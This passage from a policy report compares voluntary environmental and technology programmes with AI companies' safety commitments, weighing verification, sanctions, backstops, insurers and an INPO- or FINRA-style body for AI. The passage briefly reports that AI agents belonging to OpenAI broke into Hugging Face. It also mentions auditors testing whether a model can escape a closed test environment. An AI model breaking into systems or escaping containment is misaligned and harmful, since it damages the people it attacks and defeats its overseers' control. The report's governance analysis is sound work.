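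Researchers disagree about whether such studies overstate or understate the benefits of voluntary programmes. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that poor data and self-selection have led to overstatement. Matisoff (2015) replies that the statistical models may control for the factors that make a programme work, and may miss changes in what a whole industry considers normal. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) show how programmes can also affect firms that never join, for example by spreading information about cleaner technology. Comparisons with non-members then understate the programme's effect, as may have happened with Responsible Care.

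Even if these effects are large, voluntary programmes are probably not a substitute for law. Morgenstern and Pizer's *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* summarises research on seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and concludes that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

Most studies cover only one programme, so they can't compare designs. To compare them, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous governance did more to improve their members' environmental performance. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* (Li, 2021), a doctoral dissertation with its own meta-analysis, also found that design differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

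This is the best evidence that design matters at all. But a programme's governance quality depends on several mechanisms, so the overall result doesn't show which one a programme needs most. Combining studies also doesn't remove the self-selection in each one.

### Backstops and regulatory scrutiny

A backstop has the strongest evidence of any feature, because studies comparing firms under different degrees of pressure support it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to study when sites that had committed to regulate themselves actually improved their compliance.

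Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats complicates Segerson's model, in which a higher chance of regulation makes a firm more willing to volunteer. A threat may persuade more firms to sign, including some that only want the threat to go away. Steady inspection of a whole industry may therefore work better than a warning aimed at one company. The evidence compares many similar sites over a decade, but it is not experimental, since regulators don't choose at random which sites to watch.

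The 33/50 programme fits the same pattern. Before it began, EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals involved. Companies also cut their releases more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, perhaps because regulation was more likely there. The case that the threat of regulation helps voluntary programmes is fairly strong, since it is also supported by the laboratory experiments of Suter and colleagues and the earlier finding that this threat reduced emissions more than voluntary commitments did. But of the eight programmes in the table, only INPO clearly had a backstop.

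### Verification, sanctions and specific duties

Controlled studies have also examined outside verification, with mixed results. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* used data on thousands of US factories to study ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires an independent audit for certification. The standard attracted companies with better environmental records, and those that adopted it improved further. Earlier studies of programmes without verification found much less favourable results.

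The improvement may be small. Coglianese and Nash note that in one of the most sophisticated studies of ISO 14001, certified sites were out of compliance with the law for only about one week less than other sites. The evidence on consumer labels is thinner. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies. Fourteen used methods likely to give credible results, and only six of those found a benefit. Responsible Care's compulsory certification had no detectable effect.

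The case for verification is stronger when the goal is to find out whether a company's claims are true. Members of a US government greenhouse gas registry could choose what to report, and officials did not monitor them carefully, so they were able to report reductions while their emissions increased. A check of each company's total emissions would have exposed this, even if it had done nothing to reduce them.

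In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) call audits, public disclosure and sanctions the "swords" that a programme can use against members who break their promises. They don't recommend one combination for every programme, because enforcement is expensive and firms break promises for different reasons. A small firm that doesn't know how to comply may need training more than punishment.

The evidence for sanctions in particular is limited. Lenox and Nash compared four programmes, but looked only at which firms joined. Researchers credited the success of negotiated environmental agreements in Chile to clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and sanctions, and to a fairly strong regulator. A government could reasonably copy the whole package, but the Chilean case doesn't show what would happen if one part were left out.

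Specific duties have slightly better support. Potoski and Prakash cite some evidence that programmes with more extensive, specific and demanding requirements for environmental management produce larger improvements. But strict terms can put firms off joining, as in the participation paradox.

### Gatekeepers, small groups and review dates

Gatekeepers can clearly get firms to join. The US car industry requires many of its suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, and Potoski and Prakash found that firms adopt the standard more often when their country exports to places where it is already common. But this evidence doesn't show that gatekeepers improve compliance. That claim rests mainly on the cases of recombinant DNA and the chemical distributors, and in both the gatekeeper also insisted on checks.

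Almost all the evidence that it helps to have a few firms with a shared reputation comes from INPO. The explanation is plausible, because firms in a small group can watch each other more easily and each has more to lose from another's mistake. But it is of little use to programme designers, who usually can't control how many firms an industry has.

Fixed review dates have the weakest record. The American and British nanotechnology schemes each ran for a planned two years and attracted few firms. NIH frequently revised its recombinant DNA guidelines without a fixed date. A review can also weaken a programme. Potoski and Prakash warn that sponsors may quietly relax the rules once a programme has a good reputation. They suggest requiring a large majority for rule changes or giving outsiders some authority over them.

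### How long hardening took, and why

The time from the first voluntary rules to a related binding rule has ranged from 2 to 16 years:

| | Voluntary rules | Binding rule | Years | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | 1974 | 1976, condition of NIH grants | 2 | Scientists asked NIH for guidelines |
| **Embryo editing** | 2015 | 2021, Chinese criminal law | 5 | Scandal |
| **Automated vehicles** | 2016 | 2021, crash reports | 5 | Unclear, though a death in 2018 had increased the pressure |
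| **Nanomaterials** | 2008 | 2017, US reporting rule | 9 | Poor response to the voluntary programme |
| **Synthetic DNA** | 2010 | 2026, condition of US research funding | 16 | Presidential orders, partly because of AI |

The median is five years, but it would be a poor forecast for a new programme because it counts only programmes that led to binding rules, which makes hardening look faster and more certain than it is. The table leaves out INPO, for example, which has remained a private body for 47 years. Responsible Care is hard to date because government rules gradually came to cover most of its activities, and nobody knows how much the programme contributed to that.

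Scandal is the clearest cause in only one case, embryo editing. After the fatal automated-vehicle crash in Tempe, the independent National Transportation Safety Board made recommendations to NHTSA. NHTSA rejected the main ones two years after the crash, and its later order covered crash reporting instead. Disasters can also lead to soft law, as Bhopal and Three Mile Island did.

Industry demand alone has not been enough. DNA manufacturers have asked Congress for a screening law, but the binding policy of 2026 came from the White House and covers only federally funded research. None of the five rules came directly from a review planned from the start. The closest example is EPA's interim report on nanomaterials, which came about eight years before the agency finished a rule.

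Soft law can also become binding with little controversy when an agency needs a text and a voluntary one already exists. The cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began as voluntary guidance and became the basis for binding requirements at several federal agencies, according to an article by the legal scholar Emile Loza de Siles described in Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021).

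Existing legal powers help explain the fastest cases. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and NHTSA could already demand information about possible defects, so neither had to wait for Congress. But such powers don't guarantee speed. EPA was slow to issue its nanomaterials rule, even though it did so under an existing chemicals law. The current DNA screening policy came 20 years after an advisory board recommended using federal grants to require screening.

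The binding rules were often narrower than the earlier voluntary programs. EPA's rule did not require companies to test nanomaterials, and NHTSA's order did not require safety assessments.

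## How AI commitments compare, and what the record predicts

The older programmes with the best evidence of compliance all had outside verification, a real sanction and a gatekeeper. The AI commitments mostly lack these. The table below scores four AI commitments by the same rules as the historical programmes. "Not yet" means that a feature is planned or possible but has not taken effect.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | EU code, 2025 |
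|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific duties** | No? Outsiders can check a few, but most set no standard | Yes? A missing framework is a clear breach, but companies choose their own thresholds | Yes? A missed deadline is a clear breach, but weak controls are not | Yes? Companies must send officials certain documents, but decide much of the content |
| **Outside verification** | No. Companies did not agree to inspections | No. Outsiders see only what companies publish | Not yet. Companies have until 31 December to engage auditors | Yes? Officials receive unpublished reports, but may not test the claims in them |
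| **Real sanction** | No. No company is known to have lost anything for a breach | No. Mistral and Z.ai published no framework and faced no known penalty | No. The accord has no penalties | Not yet. Officials could not impose fines until August 2026 |
| **Gatekeeper** | No. No major customer or insurer is known to insist on it | No. Same reason | No. Same reason | No. Same reason |
| **Backstop** | No? The White House wanted binding rules, but Congress was not close to passing any | No? Europe had its AI Act, but most countries had nothing similar | No? State laws require frameworks but not audits, and the president opposes a federal law | Yes. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign |
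| **Few firms, one reputation** | Yes? 16 companies | Yes? 20 companies | Yes? Six companies | Yes? Few companies make models that pose systemic risk |
| **Review date** | No. The promises last until regulation replaces them | No? The Paris summit was a deadline for frameworks, not a review | No? It has deadlines but no date for a review | Yes? Formal European standards are due to replace it |

The effect of reputation is uncertain because the public may not blame every AI developer for one company's failure. The 2023 commitments called for some third-party oversight, but an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) pointed out that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

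The accord's backstop is the most debatable answer. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off a newly released model, Fable 5. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The government can therefore stop a release without a new law. But the threat of such action encourages companies to keep a promise only if they expect breaking it to trigger that action, and no rule connects these powers to the accord.

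### The closest precedents

The 2023 commitments most resemble Responsible Care before its 2002 reform. Both covered many subjects in loose language and left companies to describe their own progress. However, researchers could check Responsible Care against legally required emissions records. AI has no equivalent public record, so a similar failure would be harder to detect.

The Seoul commitments are more like the safety self-assessments for automated vehicles, because companies publish a document in their own words and no official grades it. But the Seoul commitments had a deadline and a list of signatories. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a flurry of new frameworks around the Paris summit. Sixty per cent of signatories eventually published one, compared with about 35% of automated vehicle developers. The Seoul companies also promised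 to stop in extreme cases, which the vehicle regulator never asked any developer to do.

The accord most resembles Responsible Care after the reform, when members had to hire auditors to check their management systems. Those auditors needed accreditation and worked to a common standard, but the accord provides neither. However, an AI auditor could test a model directly, for example by checking whether it can escape from a closed test environment. That would be more informative than checking whether a company has a procedure for preventing escapes.

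The European code comes closest to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because each works alongside a regulator that can punish companies. But INPO sends experienced staff to watch people at work, while European officials mainly read documents that companies provide under the code. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, whereas Meta refused to sign the code.

### Predictions to check by the end of 2028

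The earlier cases suggest five predictions. Each applies only if its condition is met, and each has at least one counterexample.

| Prediction | Supporting cases | Counterexample | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a duty sets no measurable standard, companies will report that they met it | Responsible Care's pollution code, Salesforce's account of its 2023 promises | Anthropic withdrew promises it had barely defined instead of calling them kept | Two or more accord companies admit that their controls are not "robust" before a leak, lawsuit or incident forces them to |
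| If a duty is costly and nobody outside checks it, companies will fall behind | Safety tests on nanomaterials, AI companies' promises to pause | Several DNA manufacturers paid for screening before any law required it | First audits find that most companies' security already matches their written policies |
| If users can choose their developer, companies outside the commitments will limit the protection against misuse | DNA screening, embryo editing | Chemical companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster after it started | Most serious misuse involves signatories' models, even though equally capable models without safeguards are available |
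| If promises become binding, an incident or a request from industry will be the cause, not a planned review | Embryo editing, recombinant DNA | EPA's nanomaterials rule followed its own review of the voluntary programme, though eight years later | A binding rule comes from a scheduled government review and differs from what companies requested |
| If Congress passes an AI safety law, it will leave out a general duty to hold back dangerous models | The California and New York laws | NIH made its recombinant DNA rules stricter than the Asilomar recommendations | A federal law prohibits the release of models that pose unreasonable risks |

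The prediction about vague duties is the most likely to come true, and so the least informative. All six accord companies will probably announce by the end of January that they have adopted minimum standards, because they write the standards themselves.

More demanding duties offer a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that outside assessors are working inside their companies, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have announced no such arrangement. The first audits at those four will therefore examine security that may have had little outside scrutiny. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and if they don't, the public won't be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

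The prediction about non-signatories covers only misuse, because the known accidents of 2026 involved signatories. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. All three companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Someone who wants help with a crime can look for the least careful developer, but an accident during testing is most likely to be serious at a company with very capable models, and most of those companies have signed at least one set of commitments.

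Hardening has become difficult to test because almost any law passed now would follow both an incident, the Hugging Face attack, and requests from industry. Thomas notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026. The president's AI task force offers a cleaner test. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Judging by the headline, a strict rule is not the most likely result.

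### Why AI may do worse

AI changes much faster than the technologies INPO and NIH dealt with. INPO inspects a nuclear plant about every two years, and the reactor is much the same at each visit. An AI auditor on that schedule would miss whole generations of models. Slow updating is a problem for law too. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer cites a 2017 survey that found the US government had never updated 68% of its regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Fast change is therefore a reason to check companies more often, whether the rules they follow are voluntary or binding.

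Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. Marchant wrote in the Carnegie Council essay that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, for example because its products must work with other companies' products. Following AI guidelines may instead reduce a company's profits. Nuclear utilities could accept INPO's demands partly because they hardly competed with one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers.

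Countries compete as well, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer 2024), suggests that an international race might be the greatest source of risk from AI. Restraint in one country can encourage its rivals. Around the start of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that fission weapons were possible and lobbied Moscow harder, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Szilard's plan relied on secrecy, so it is only a partial guide to what would happen if a company openly paused.

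Some harms from AI may also be impossible to reverse. The chemical and nuclear industries set up their programmes after disasters and had time to improve them. But a developer can't recall a model once people have copied its weights. Vermeer's study describes how US export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software, which was also easy to copy.

Scientists at Asilomar also had the advantage of broadly agreeing on the danger and being able to test it. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI development is unlikely to succeed without similar agreement, and points out that companies ignored a 2023 call for a pause, as did many of the people who had signed it. A shocking incident might change this, though the Hugging Face attack has not yet led to an agreed pause.

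### Why AI may do better

Only a few companies can build the most capable models. According to Thomas, only a handful of the models on the market in July 2026 had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. INPO had to bring together dozens of utilities, and Responsible Care operated in an industry of about 1,500 firms. A small group can watch its members more easily, but the group of AI companies will grow if training a dangerous model gets cheaper.

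Those companies also depend on specialised chips and huge data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and use 5 gigawatts of power. A project that big would be very hard to hide, and its suppliers could refuse to serve it. But this advantage applies mainly to training, because running a finished model takes far less equipment and copying one takes almost none.

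Public attention to AI is also intense. Lawfare reports that 80% of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. This gives companies a reason to sign commitments and politicians a reason to enforce them. Still, the chemical industry faced intense attention after Bhopal and responded with a programme that did not reduce pollution. Public concern is more useful when people can find out which companies keep their promises.

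### Cloud companies, insurers and government buyers

Cloud companies could act as gatekeepers, because many developers rent computers from them. Thomas proposes a law that would stop cloud hosts and resellers from offering foreign models unless a US standards body had certified them. The law would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who could still find the models elsewhere. Without a law, cloud companies have little reason to turn away their largest customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so refusing a customer might look like an attempt to exclude a competitor.

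Insurers have a better record, at least in nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that a utility must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. Reddy, who writes about insurance and AI, argues that each reactor owner has a reason to monitor the others because they share liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

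Six AI companies could set up a similar scheme, with each carrying $1 billion of its own insurance. If an accident at one of them caused $7 billion of damage, its insurance would pay the first billion and the six companies would split the rest, paying $1 billion each. Every company would then have a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An auditor that depends on a developer for business may be tempted to approve it, while an insurer that approves a careless developer has to pay for the damage. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how insurers already do something similar for computer security, asking customers about their safeguards and charging less to those with good ones.

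But insurers are pulling back from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. They need past losses to set prices, and a catastrophe could cost more than they can pay. Even the nuclear scheme limits how much the industry owes. Insurance is therefore more promising for hacking and other moderate harms than for the worst risks. A legislature would probably also have to make insurance compulsory, since a company that finds an insurer too demanding could otherwise go without.

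Government buyers could act soonest. Thomas points out that the president could make compliance with approved standards a condition of federal contracts without waiting for Congress. RAND researchers have outlined a programme in which the government would authorise developers for federal use. But agencies need something to measure companies against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plans for audits and purchasing rules in OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated.

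Government buyers have goals besides safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon pushed for fewer limits. Federal agencies are also probably a smaller part of the market for AI than for synthetic DNA, where US grant rules can influence companies abroad.

A gatekeeper has little effect on people who don't need its cooperation. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the example of the polygraph. An American court rejected polygraph evidence in the 1920s, and judges have mostly kept it out of trials since. Yet a 1983 report to Congress estimated that organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year when hiring.

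### What an INPO for AI would need

Many researchers think AI can borrow from nuclear safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that AI lacks the centralised control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons, but argues that civilian nuclear power is a fairer comparison. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also draw on aviation and conclude that industry groups can help because the companies have the expertise. AI already has such a group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not inspect its members as INPO, the US nuclear industry's group, does.

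Recent proposals go further than INPO. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Its rules have the force of law, while INPO relies on peer pressure, the insurer and the nuclear regulator.

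Legal force matters most for new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, although at least one, TerraPower, has joined (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). If INPO struggles to recruit newcomers after more than 45 years, a voluntary equivalent for AI would probably struggle too, because new developers appear more often in AI and have less to lose.

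The organisation would also need inspectors. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so 300 of them would cost $300 million, or $50 million for each of the six accord companies. The largest developers could afford that. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on computing providers, who would pass it on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its share.

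Staff on loan would be a harder problem. A nuclear engineer who inspects another utility's plant probably won't learn much that helps win its customers, but an engineer from OpenAI could learn a great deal at Google. Thomas proposes using permanent staff and letting companies lend people only to help draft rules. Independent directors would outnumber those from industry, as they do at FINRA, by 12 to 10.

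The group would still need a regulator behind it. INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by giving damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency could ask the AI body to write a rule by a certain date and write its own if the response was inadequate. Congress would have to give the agency its powers, make membership compulsory and exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. In the meantime, Thomas thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version with antitrust protection.

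Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) recommends federal standards that could never fall below a level already set. This would prevent the loosening seen in companies' own frameworks. But NIH kept scientists' support partly by relaxing its recombinant DNA rules when the danger proved smaller than they had feared. A better rule would allow standards to fall if an independent body agreed that the evidence justified it.

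### The wider argument over soft law

Neither Marchant nor Thierer, the best-known defenders of soft law for AI, thinks promises are enough. Marchant says soft law may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others," and that it works better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people see it as legitimate. Thierer calls it a "second-best option" for a country whose legislature can't keep up, and expects courts and regulators to remain as a backstop.

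Thierer also makes an important exception, saying that strict precautions are easiest to justify when harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. AI developers warn of catastrophic harm, so this argument for soft law doesn't clearly extend to their most dangerous models. People who disagree about those models may be disagreeing about how likely the harm is rather than about soft law.

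The legal scholar Ryan Calo takes the other side in "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law," published in Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The image of a carousel fits Washington since then. The White House announced voluntary commitments in 2023 and again in 2026, and Congress passed no general AI safety law in between. The image fits California and Europe less well, because both turned some of the companies' practices into legal duties.

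Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles from the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph: self-policing is not enough, people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and reviews must recur. The historical programmes strongly support the first principle. Cambridge's citizens' board supports the second, although INPO seems to have improved safety with very little public involvement. The evidence for recurring reviews is weaker, because the programmes with fixed review dates did badly. Such reviews may still be necessary for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but someone needs the power to act on the results.

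In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen say they would prefer an international treaty, but think governments should start with soft law because it can prepare the way for one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, was not legally binding when countries adopted it.

Vermeer doubts that any single precedent fits AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear controls. If it is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer recommends something closer to the governance of genetic engineering, with trusted scientific bodies helping companies and governments agree on rules. If it poses little risk, Vermeer would leave most of its governance to the private sector, as with the internet.

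AI fits more than one of these descriptions today. Training a frontier model fits the nuclear description, while a capable model that anyone can download is closer to genetic engineering. The study deliberately leaves out synthetic biology, although DNA manufacturers may be the closest match. They are private companies selling a useful product that a few customers could misuse, and the careful ones lose business to competitors that don't check for misuse.
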